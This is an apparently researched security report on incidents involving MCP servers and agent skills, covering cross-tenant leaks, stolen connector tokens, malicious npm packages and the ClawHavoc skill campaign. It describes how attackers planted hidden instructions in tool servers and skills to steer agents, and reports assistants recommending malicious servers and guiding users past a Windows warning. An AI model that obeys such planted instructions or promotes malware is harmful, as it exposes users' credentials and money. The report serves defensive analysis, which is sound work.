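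### Asana: data from other organisations

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects and tasks from an AI application. Asana's documentation page, *MCP Server*, labelled the server an experimental beta and warned of bugs. Many organisations used the same server, so Asana's code had to keep their data separate.

On 4 June, Asana discovered a bug that could show MCP users data from other organisations. This is called a cross-tenant exposure, where a tenant is one customer of a shared service. The security company UpGuard (2025), which quoted Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug seems to have been present since the launch, so the exposure could have lasted up to 34 days. The exposure covered projects, teams, tasks and similar records, but only within the MCP user's permissions.

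Lyons, writing for The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a flaw in the official TypeScript SDK that could cause such a leak. Servers that reused one instance for several clients could send one client's response to another. There is no reported link between this flaw and the Asana incident.

The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, which cites Asana's statement to BleepingComputer. UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server. The 1,000 are therefore probably all the organisations that had used the server, whether or not their data appeared in another organisation's results.

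Asana took the server offline and fixed the code, but it was slower to tell customers. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status notices, shows that Asana called the outage on 5 June "maintenance" and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server came back on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so each customer could decide whether to reconnect. Asana later deprecated the beta server and scheduled its shutdown for 11 May 2026.

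Asana told customers that the exposure was "not a result of a hack", and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. But Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently could not rule out such viewing. People who received another organisation's data might not have noticed, because an assistant asked to summarise overdue tasks might mix another company's tasks in with the user's own. TechRadar advised users to check their AI-generated summaries for information from other organisations.

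### Smithery: from a build setting to 3,000 servers

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts many of them, so users do not have to run the servers themselves. In October 2025 the security company GitGuardian reported a path traversal flaw in Smithery's build system. Anthropic's filesystem server had the same type of flaw, but this one exposed files on Smithery's own machine.

Developers submit a server to Smithery as a GitHub repository with a configuration file. Smithery uses Docker to package the code with everything it needs to run, then runs the resulting image on machines rented from the cloud company fly.io. One setting in the configuration file names the folder for Docker to copy into the build. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the developer's repository.

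GitGuardian's researchers submitted a test server and set this folder to the one above their repository, which turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the builds. The folder had to contain their build instructions, and the build account had to be able to read everything in it; the home folder met both conditions. The researchers used their build instructions to send themselves a list of the files there, and in a second build they retrieved a Docker settings file containing a fly.io token.

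The build machine should have needed this token only for fly.io's image store. But fly.io uses one type of token both for storing images and for controlling machines, and Smithery's token had permission to do both. The researchers used it to list Smithery's 3,243 applications, most of which were hosted MCP servers and some of which were parts of Smithery's own service. The token also let them run commands with full administrator rights. They recorded incoming traffic on one server and found an API key for the search company Brave in a client's request.

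An attacker could have done the same on the other servers. GitGuardian adds that an attacker who controlled a server could have changed its responses to send prompt injections to every agent that used it.

GitGuardian found the path traversal on 10 June 2025 and reported the full attack to Smithery on 13 June. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the token and deployed a partial fix on 14 June, and completed the repair on 15 June. One advantage of hosting is that Smithery could close the hole for all its customers in two days without any of them having to install an update.

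The repair could not protect keys that someone had already copied. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers use long-lived API keys instead of OAuth, so a stolen key can keep working until its owner replaces it. GitGuardian reports no evidence of exploitation, but does not say which logs anyone searched or how long the flaw had existed. Its report is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody had used the flaw before.

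### Why one fault reaches so many customers

If 3,000 developers had each run their own server, a token stolen from one of them would normally have opened one server. Smithery's token opened about 3,000. Suppose each server had two users, and each user sent one key. An attacker who listened for long enough could then have collected:

3,000 servers × 2 users × 1 key = 6,000 keys

The figure of two users per server is an assumption, and many hosted servers may have had none. The result is consistent with GitGuardian's estimate that the attack could have exposed the secrets of thousands of clients for hundreds of services.

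Hosting does not necessarily make the average loss any worse. Suppose that every operator, large or small, has a 1% chance each year of a fault that gives an attacker full control:

| Arrangement | Servers lost in one break-in | Average number lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 developers, one server each | 1 | 3,000 × 1% = 30 |
| One host with 3,000 servers | 3,000 | 3,000 × 1% = 30 |

The averages are equal, but the developers lose about 30 servers every year, while the host loses no servers in most years and all of them in one year out of a hundred. A host with a security team may be much less likely to have a fault than a developer working alone, which would make hosting safer on average.

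Attackers choose their targets, which weakens this defence of hosting. They can justify far more effort to breach 3,000 servers than one, so a host needs much better protection than a single developer to be equally safe. GitGuardian compares Smithery with Salesloft, a sales software company that stored OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts. In August 2025 Cloudflare learned that attackers had abused Salesloft's Drift integration to reach Cloudflare's data and that of hundreds of other organisations.

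### Composio: an attacker inside a connector service

Composio connects its customers' agents to applications such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack, and stores the tokens that give access to users' accounts. On 21 May 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had broken into its internal systems. It described the intrusion in a bulletin that it updated over the following days (Composio, 2026).

According to the bulletin, the attacker tried many attack patterns generated by a language model until one worked against an internal AI agent that monitored Composio's systems and reported broken connectors. The attacker used this agent to reach the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools, and eventually ran their own code there. The attacker also used some employees' stolen Gmail tokens to get into secondary systems that allowed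 sign-in through an emailed link.

Composio calls the attacker highly skilled and "likely augmented by advanced AI systems". The speed and the generated attack patterns make AI assistance plausible, but Composio also had a reason to describe the attacker as exceptional, because it had just lost its customers' credentials. The design of its systems mattered at least as much as the attacker's skill, since an agent meant to report faults gave the attacker a path to systems with much greater privileges.

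Composio listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 41 connections to other services, nearly half of which were its own test accounts. It described the total as about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held roughly 1.7 million:

5,042 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 1,680,000

The 0.3% is best read as a minimum. The attacker "likely had access to" a cache with 5,241 Composio API keys, which customers' applications use to act through the service. Before the incident, customers could set Composio to return users' access tokens in full, so a stolen key might have given access to more accounts. Composio said that, beyond the listed connections, "the impact is not known".

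The company deleted every Composio API key created before the night of 22 May and revoked the tokens it could across about 100 services. It could not cancel most of the API keys that users had entered by hand, so it asked more than 50 other providers for help and told users to replace the keys themselves.

Some of Composio's customers provided services to customers of their own. One of them, the agent platform Hyperagent, disabled all its Composio integrations on 23 May after finding unusual activity related to its Composio account, according to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Mintlify also ended its Composio integrations and reported that its GitHub and GitLab connections were safe because it had always handled them itself. None of these companies confirmed that the attacker had used a customer's token to take data, but the attacker compromised a real service, and many users lost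 access to their tools while the companies responded.

Composio has since described stronger protections. O'Leary (2026) writes in *Two questions every security review asks us* that the company now stores its API keys only as hashes, which can't be turned back into keys, and never returns users' tokens to applications. Each tool call runs in its own temporary container. These measures would make a stolen cache or key much less useful, but Composio still has to decrypt a user's token for each call. Customers who want to avoid that can run the part that handles tokens in their own cloud, with encryption keys that Composio doesn't hold.

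### Context.ai and Vercel: from one stored token to another company's customers

A month before the Composio intrusion, an attacker used a token stored by the AI company Context.ai to break into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Trend Micro traces the attack to around February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. A Vercel employee had connected Context.ai to a work Google account. According to Arcade, the attacker used the stored token to enter that account and then Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then took some customers' environment variables, settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys. Customers could mark these variables as sensitive, and the attacker got ones they had left unmarked.

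An attacker took customers' secrets, and someone later offered the data for sale at $2 million, which is stronger evidence of harm than in the other cases. Arcade, which competes in the market for agent credentials, stresses that no MCP flaw was involved. The case is still relevant to companies that host tools, because they store the same kind of token for the same purpose. Trend Micro groups it with attacks involving the AI gateway LiteLLM, where attackers also targeted credentials that developers had stored.

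### Finding out who saw the data

An incident notice can establish that data was exposed, for how long and to which group of users. Whether anyone viewed the data is much harder to determine, because the requests in a cross-tenant exposure come from legitimate customers. To find the leaks, the company has to compare the organisation that made each request with the owner of each record it received, which is possible only if the company's logs contain both. Asana let customers request logs of their own users' activity, which left part of this work to them.

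The service that a stolen token opens usually has the best record of how the token was used. Someone with a stolen GitHub token reads the files at GitHub, and Composio may never see the request. Composio therefore published 24 internet addresses linked to the attacker so that customers could search other services' logs for them. It advised customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 to 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, though Hyperagent gave a possible start about two hours earlier. A search for the listed addresses would miss an attacker who had switched to a new one.

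O'Leary notes that Composio by default keeps the full content of requests and responses for up to a year. Investigators could use these logs to reconstruct what an attacker read, but an attacker who gained access to them would find up to a year of customers' data in one place.

A company's first notice may also be wrong. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio initially indicated Hatz AI was not affected, then late on 23 May advised all users to replace their keys and reset their connected accounts. In the Vercel case, Trend Micro cites a customer who reported an alert about a leaked credential nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach.

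Some organisations never disclose their exposures. On 20 March 2026, UpGuard found a private equity firm's MCP server exposing sensitive data to the internet. According to UpGuard's *Shared Context*, UpGuard alerted the firm that day and, when the data was still accessible on 23 March, emailed two employees at their personal addresses. The data became inaccessible later that day, but the firm never replied or publicly disclosed the exposure.

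## Malicious tool servers and compromised agent packages

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. Its official MCP server, whose code is on GitHub, lets an agent send email through a customer's account. In September 2025 someone copied that code and published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, as postmark-mcp. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so anyone who looked for it there found the copy.

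The copy worked as advertised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied (BCC) the publisher on every email the agent sent, including any password resets, invoices or internal memos. Recipients couldn't see the added address, and the model received only confirmation that the email had been sent.

Koi found the change when its scanner flagged the new version. It calls postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Koi's researchers wrote to the publisher, who deleted the package from npm without replying. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record, dates from 26 September, nine days after the release.

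Deleting the package from npm stopped new downloads, but installed copies kept sending email to the publisher until users removed them. npm copies a package's files to the user's machine, and the host can keep starting that copy after the original is deleted. Users received no alert on their machines to remove it. Because removing the package doesn't recall emails already sent, Koi and Postmark advise users to replace any password or key they emailed while the malicious version was running.

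### How many emails the publisher received

Koi estimated the damage from the number of downloads:

1,500 downloads a week × 20% in use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Only the figure of 1,500 weekly downloads is a measurement. Koi presents the rest as a guess, and elsewhere in the same post it counts all 1,500 downloads as compromised machines, which contradicts its own 20% estimate.

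ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads and dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. The download figures of 1,643 and 1,500 are compatible if the package existed for less than two weeks. In that case, the 1,500 were nearly all of its downloads, and it did not steadily gain 300 new organisations a week.

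The total also includes the fifteen clean versions and automated downloads. If 50 mirror sites and security scanners had each fetched all sixteen versions, they would account for 800 downloads, nearly half the total. A developer may also install a package, try it once and forget it. The estimate depends heavily on the share of downloads that became working installations:

| Share of 1,643 downloads in use | Installations | Emails copied per day, at 10 to 50 each |
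|---|---|---|
| 20% (Koi's assumption) | 329 | 3,290 to 16,450 |
| 5% | 82 | 820 to 4,100 |
| 1% | 16 | 160 to 800 |

The 5% and 1% rows are guesses, like Koi's 20%. They show that the published data fit anything from a few hundred emails a day to many thousands. Even so, ThaiCERT quotes Koi's chief technology officer as saying that the line was enough "to steal thousands of emails". Postmark could probably count the emails, because its service would have delivered the blind copies and logged the address, but its statement gives no number.

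### Whether the publisher added the line

Koi blames the publisher, a software engineer who used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects, and wonders whether he had money troubles. Postmark describes a malicious actor who used the clean versions to build trust. NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) instead reports that someone compromised the publisher's account.

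The evidence suggests that the publisher was responsible, rather than someone who had hijacked his account. The copies went to a domain that Koi believes belonged to another of his side projects, and whoever controlled the account deleted the package after Koi contacted him. A hijacker could have done both, but only by taking over the domain as well as the npm account. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the hijacker would also have chosen a package that was two days old and had hardly any users.

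Those dates also count against Koi's picture of a trusted tool that went bad. Two days is very little time for developers to come to rely on a server, whatever its version number. The fifteen clean releases may have been preparation for an attack, or the developer may have been fixing mistakes in quick succession. Either way, servers can change between versions without notice, so a user who had carefully inspected 1.0.15 would not have known what 1.0.16 contained.

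### Fake servers on GitHub

The postmark-mcp publisher supplied a working tool and stole the data that passed through it. Later attackers mostly used their tools to deliver malware that steals everything it can find on the machine.

Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an early case. The operators of SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware, had previously targeted people looking for pirated software. In this attack, they copied an OpenAI engineer's MCP server for the Oura ring, which tracks its wearer's sleep, and added a disguised script to the download. According to Straiker, they used at least five fake GitHub accounts to copy the project and pose as its contributors, then got the malicious version listed in MCP registries. The script installed StealC, which steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.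 Straiker writes that the attack exposed thousands of developers but does not say how many were victims.

By July 2026 the same malware had spread much further. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or as skills, the instruction folders that agents load. Public registries listed them more than 600 times. One supposed server for the data platform Databricks promised 263 tools, but its download held only a launcher, a renamed script interpreter and a script disguised as a text file, with no MCP server. A separate campaign, ClawHavoc, also used fake skills.

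Island measured more than 14 million downloads across about 200 of the repositories. The three largest it named were a web-page parser, a résumé reader and an image generator, so the total is weak evidence of demand for fake MCP servers.

Island also asked AI assistants to find tools, without giving them any links. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious server for the retailer Walmart, and ChatGPT called it the best place to start. Claude Code preferred a genuine skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps, including how to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude examined the files and refused. These are single examples, so they don't establish a failure rate, but an attacker with hundreds of fake repositories can succeed even if assistants make such mistakes only occasionally.

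### Malware that runs before the first tool call

In November 2026 the application security company Apiiro reported two fake MCP servers for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The servers offered to check whether a wallet had earned enough points for a token giveaway, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). To install one, the user had to copy the project from GitHub and add it to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

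When the agent started the server, the server's main function also started a hidden background task. In Apiiro's Windows test, the task fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. The program installed Beretta, a stealer that no earlier report had named, and a clipboard hijacker that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own. This all happened before the agent called any tool, so reviewing each tool call would not have prevented it.

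The attackers, whose operation Apiiro calls MIOU, also manipulated GitHub's search. One of their repositories came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 commits, which kept the projects looking active. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) adds that the attackers published nothing on npm or on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, so tools that scan those registries could not find the operation. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding more two days later.

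The hijacker contained 23 addresses, which had received about $49,900 since February. This is the best financial evidence in any of these cases, but The Hacker News notes that the figure measures money received rather than victims' losses. Not all of the money can be attributed to MCP servers, because only two of the 36 live repositories Apiiro found were MCP servers. The others included trading bots and wallet tools.

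Total losses could also be higher, because Beretta steals the contents of wallets and browsers directly, and that money doesn't have to pass through the 23 addresses. Apiiro found three other wallets that were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough to cover transaction fees, and it infers that the attackers held the keys. It did not publish the number of victims.

### Borrowed names and a false investor

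Some attackers rely on users getting a package's name slightly wrong. The official GitHub server's npm name was `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`, and only the project can publish names that start with `@modelcontextprotocol/`. Anyone could register the plain name `mcp-server-github`. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) reports that a package with that name sent the computer's name and the current folder to its publisher as soon as npm installed it.

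The publisher of another MCP server package described similar data collection as telemetry, the usage data that many legitimate programs send. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* rejects that description because the package collected the user's code-hosting identities and cloud account details during installation, without disclosing this in its documentation. This is fair, since users can't decline collection they don't know about. But the record also advises treating the whole computer as compromised, the same advice given for a password stealer. A count of malicious packages can therefore include very different degrees of harm.

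A fake investment firm, Apex Accelerator, contacted some of its targets directly. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026), it offered cryptocurrency founders investment and free Claude and Gemini credits, and asked some of them to run its "due diligence" tool. It presented one of its npm packages as an MCP server with 18 security tools. Elastic Security Labs found that the packages installed stealers and backdoors on Windows and macOS, and that the audit tools produced fake findings.

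The firm also distributed a legitimate coding agent altered to send its model requests through the attackers' services. Such requests usually contain the user's instructions and parts of their code, which the attackers can then read. They could also alter the model's replies, though Elastic does not appear to have reported that they did.

### Malware that plants a rogue server

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that didn't need the victim to choose an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* counts at least 19 npm packages involved, published under two names. Some of the packages have names that slightly misspell those of popular packages such as claude-code and supports-color (Raj, 2026, *SANDWORM_MODE*).

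CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) traces the infection. When a program loads the package, the malware collects npm tokens, passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and immediately sends out the cryptocurrency keys. It then waits 48 to 96 hours before unpacking its main part on a developer's machine, but unpacks it without delay on an automated build server, which may exist for only a few minutes. The main part uses the stolen tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. If the malware can neither spread nor send data out, it destroys the user's files.

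It also writes a small MCP server to a hidden folder and adds an entry for it to the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf. (SecurityWeek lists Claude Code in place of Claude Desktop.) The server offers tools with harmless-sounding names such as `scan_dependencies`. CyberInsider reports that the tools contain hidden instructions for the model to collect the user's access keys without mentioning it.

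The malware can already read those keys itself, so the attackers probably planted the server for other reasons, such as persistence and camouflage. npm removed the packages, and a developer may delete an infected one too, but the server stays in the configuration and starts again with the editor. It is also hard to spot, because a security program would see a trusted assistant opening files, which is routine. CrowdStrike studied 14 of the worm's behaviours and found a usable signal for nine, but only two of those were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. The delay before the main part runs also makes detection harder, because a company may have deleted its record of the installation by then.

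CrowdStrike doesn't describe any victim whose assistant followed the hidden instructions. A model might refuse them, and the malware can steal most of the same data without the assistant. The planted server therefore matters most during cleanup, because a developer who finds the malicious package also has to check the configuration of every agent on the machine.

Nobody has established who wrote the worm. SC Media reports that Socket could not tell whether it came from the people behind Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread through npm in late 2025, or from imitators.

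### Genuine packages under an attacker's control

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of MemOS packages on npm and PyPI under the packages' real names. MemOS, made by the company MemTensor, is software that gives AI agents a long-term memory. Watching for misspelt names or copied projects would not have protected its users.

The attackers submitted changes to MemTensor's code on GitHub. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) traces these changes to a maintainer's account. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026), citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reports that the changes made MemTensor's automated release process leak its publishing tokens to the attackers. With those tokens, the attackers could publish packages under MemTensor's name.

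The npm package connects the OpenClaw agent to the memory service. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, and the two in between were clean. 林 suggests that the attackers were testing their malware. The maintainers may instead have been publishing clean versions while the attackers still held a token.

The npm package started its stealer, sckit, when the agent's gateway started and again each time the agent looked something up in its memory. Many malicious npm packages instead run during installation, which some security tools watch for. At each lookup, this package also passed sckit the user's prompt, which may contain a customer's details or a pasted password that a search for credential files would miss. The Python package ran sckit as soon as a program loaded it.

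Malicious versions of MemTensor's npm and PyPI packages appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. Zanki (2026) published Socket's warning, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, at about 09:17. The sckit malware can use any tokens it steals to publish infected packages, but 林 reports that researchers had not seen it spread beyond MemTensor. There is no public count of affected users.

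A similar attack hit Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python package for building agents, on 17 November. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the cloud security company Wiz, dates the first malicious version to 20:35 UTC and the second to 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by about 21:30. The cause is unconfirmed, but the release had no counterpart on GitHub, so someone probably uploaded it directly to PyPI. It added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the credential-stealing code ran even if the user never used the framework. The code looked mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

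Unlike the other cases, this one has an upper limit on the loss. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free account on a public website for inspecting web requests, and Read confirmed that the account captured at most 50 requests. That number is plausible, since the package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in an average 55 minutes. There may have been fewer than 50 victims, because one machine could send a request each time Python started, and researchers' test machines may have sent some. But a single request could contain working keys to several systems.

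Attackers took over other developer packages in 2026. VentureBeat reports that a malicious version of Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension with more than 2.2 million installations, stole access tokens and looked specifically for Claude Code's settings. The Nx team removed it within 11 minutes. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports that in October attackers put a credential stealer into version 0.5.144 of the Tensorlake SDK.

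### Which steps depend on an agent

| Case | Disguise | When the malicious code runs | Main target | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Copy of Postmark's server | When the agent sends an email | The emails | No confirmed count |
| Oura copy, February 2026 | Copied project with fake contributors | When the user runs the added script | Passwords, wallets, keys | No count |
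| SANDWORM_MODE, February 2026 | Misspelt package names | When a program loads the package, then after 48 to 96 hours | Keys, tokens, wallets | No count |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | None (genuine package) | When the agent starts, and at each memory lookup | Credentials and prompts | No count |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | None (genuine package) | Whenever Python starts | Azure credentials | At most 50 captured requests |
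| MIOU, November 2026 | Crypto tools with fake popularity | When the agent starts the server | Wallets, browser data, copied addresses | About $49,900 received across the operation |

Most of these attacks would work without a language model. Criminals were copying projects, misspelling names and stealing publishing tokens long before MCP existed. Beretta runs before the model does anything, and the line in postmark-mcp would have stolen email just as well in an ordinary mail program. In these cases, attackers mainly gained a new group of targets in agent users, who often install unfamiliar tools and tend to keep valuable keys on the same machine.

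A few steps in these attacks do need an agent. SANDWORM_MODE's planted server works only if a model reads its instructions, and sckit's memory trigger gave it a copy of each prompt. Apex's altered coding agent put the attackers between the user and the model. In Island's tests, the assistants recommended the malware. Some attackers also look for new kinds of credentials. SANDWORM_MODE collects keys for nine AI providers, and OSV's *MAL-2026-4445* flags an OpenClaw memory plugin that reads the user's Claude Code login and adds it to the plugin's own requests to Anthropic.

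The usual agent defences would probably have done little against postmark-mcp. A host that asks before each tool call would have shown users a normal email, because the server added the extra address only after they had approved the call. A sandbox would probably have failed too, because it would have had to let the server contact Postmark, which would then have delivered the copy. A sandbox should help a great deal against MIOU, because it can block access to browser passwords and the clipboard, which a tool that checks trading points has no reason to read.

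Waiting before installing a new release is an easy defence against takeovers. A company that waited a week before installing each release would have avoided the malicious versions of MemOS, Agent Framework and Nx Console, all of which researchers or maintainers caught within hours. The same rule would have allowed postmark-mcp 1.0.16 on 24 September, two days before the public malware record appeared. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions for them. It works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, which may not happen for projects copied straight from GitHub, like the MIOU servers.

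## Malicious skills in agent marketplaces

postmark-mcp and the altered MemTensor packages were programs. A skill can be much simpler, because its only essential part is a text file, `SKILL.md`, with instructions for a task such as summarising a video. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe how an agent uses one. It reads the skill's short description at the start of a session. When a request matches that description, it loads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. Unlike an agent that falls for a malicious support ticket, an agent that obeys a malicious skill is using the skill as intended.

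OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, where it can execute commands and change files. Most users get skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service.

Skills were easy to write and publish. An agent can already act, so a skill only has to explain the task, and a page of text may be enough. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *ClawHub Security Signals* that only about a fifth of ClawHub's skills came with any other file. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. This rule was meant to slow abuse without shutting out genuine contributors, but an attacker could meet it by opening an account and waiting a week.

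### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. Koi disclosed and named the campaign the next day. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), the researcher Oren Yomtov's OpenClaw agent had gone through every skill on ClawHub, and Yomtov checked each finding.

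The attackers advertised some skills as tools such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser, and gave others names that slightly misspelt "clawhub". The documentation was often 500 to 700 lines long, and Antiy thinks the attackers probably used AI to write it. In a section called "Prerequisites", they claimed the skill needed a helper program, for example "openclaw-agent".

On Windows, the helper was a trojan in a ZIP file on GitHub. The file was password-protected so that antivirus programs couldn't scan its contents, and the instructions gave the password. The instructions told Mac users to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Unit 42,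 the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site without editing the skill.

Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it identified to this campaign. The other six included two prediction-market tools that worked as described but opened a backdoor whenever the agent ran a search. A weather skill sent out the settings file where OpenClaw users keep the keys to their AI services.

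### Why the counts differ

Publications have put the number of malicious skills on ClawHub at 341, 824 and 1,184. The figure of 1,184 predates the figure of 824, so the three don't show steady growth.

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Skills then on ClawHub |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184, from 12 accounts | Packages in ClawHub's history, including deleted ones |
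| 16 February | Koi | 824, with over 10,700 skills on ClawHub (about 8%) | Koi's findings as the marketplace grew |
| 31 May | ClawHub's automated review | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) | Latest public versions |

Antiy's figure is higher than Koi's partly because it includes deleted packages. It may also count some skills twice. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* gives a separate count by the security company Acronis, which found 575 skills from 13 accounts. The same two accounts lead both lists:

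hightower6eu: 677 packages (Antiy) ÷ 334 skills (Acronis) ≈ 2.0

sakaen736jih: 390 packages (Antiy) ÷ 199 skills (Acronis) ≈ 2.0

The simplest explanation is that Antiy counted two versions of most skills as separate packages. In that case, its 1,184 packages would represent about 590 skills, close to the total Acronis reported.

The count also depends on the definition of "malicious". *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills in a marketplace almost as large as the one Koi scanned, and judged only 49 "likely malicious". A stricter definition could explain the low count, as could a snapshot taken just before the mass upload of 31 January. ClawHub's 206 include at least one skill that promotes ways for a browser to get past websites' bot checks, which may not harm the person who installs it.

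None of the following figures is a count of victims. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* puts downloads of hightower6eu's skills at almost 7,000, and Antiy found 14,285 downloads of 60 packages from another account. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 confirmed installations for the campaign, more than ten times the other two sources' combined downloads, and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency. Koi reports neither an installation total nor a sum stolen, so Tencent's figures are weak evidence of the damage.

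### What 703 malicious skills did

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. They started from names in public reports, then searched for other skills by the same accounts and for skills on related topics. Where ClawHub had removed a skill, they recovered it from the history of the repository that stored it. Two researchers read every skill before it entered the collection.

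Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 (81%). The paper's abstract describes the sample as "dominated by a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign", but the detailed analysis attributes only 247 skills (35%) to that campaign, and not all of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

Only twelve skills (1.7%) tried to take control of the agent itself. One added a hook to Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect other agents' instructions.

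Because the researchers started from published reports, the sample over-represents campaigns that security companies had already noticed. A single skill that quietly changes an agent's advice is harder to notice than a large campaign with hundreds of near-identical skills, so the true share of attacks on the agent could be higher than 1.7%.

### Whether the attackers deceived people or models

Trend Micro describes the campaign as a "critical evolution" in which the attacker moved from deceiving humans to manipulating AI agents. Unit 42 similarly describes skills that hijack the agent through its instructions. Antiy disagrees and classes ClawHavoc as a trick on people, a version of an older scam that uses a web page to persuade visitors to paste a command into their own computers.

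The same "Prerequisites" section could deceive a person or an agent. The instructions in Koi's example, to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into the Terminal, read as if written for a person. But an agent with command-line access could also follow them, and Guo and colleagues describe a fake Google Workspace skill as working this way. Nobody has published how many infections began with an agent and how many with a person.

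These attacks often still required a person to take part. Trend Micro found that the Mac malware showed the user a password prompt. The version it studied targeted password stores and documents, but not the settings files where agents keep their keys. So in most of these attacks, the agent at most installed ordinary malware, which then stole the data.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest why attackers might prefer malicious code to instructions alone. They generated 3,757 malicious skills and ran each in a sandbox with a real coding agent. Malicious code showed its intended behaviour in 94.5% of cases, compared with 75.8% for skills that relied only on instructions to the model. The 75.8% figure overstates how often those attacks succeeded, because the researchers counted a skill as working even if the agent recognised the attack and refused. When they hid the instructions in comments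 or invisible characters, the rate dropped to 62.5%.

Trend Micro's claim applies much better to two skills that Unit 42 found between February and May 2026. One, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. It required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question about money. The agent then recommended those products with links that could earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Neither skill needed a password stealer, because the agents themselves recommended the products or made the payments.

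### How ClawHub responded

OpenClaw's maintainers removed the reported skills by hand and had announced this by 3 February. The project's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three different users reported. Antiy called these measures necessary but far from sufficient, because someone has to notice a bad skill before reporting it.

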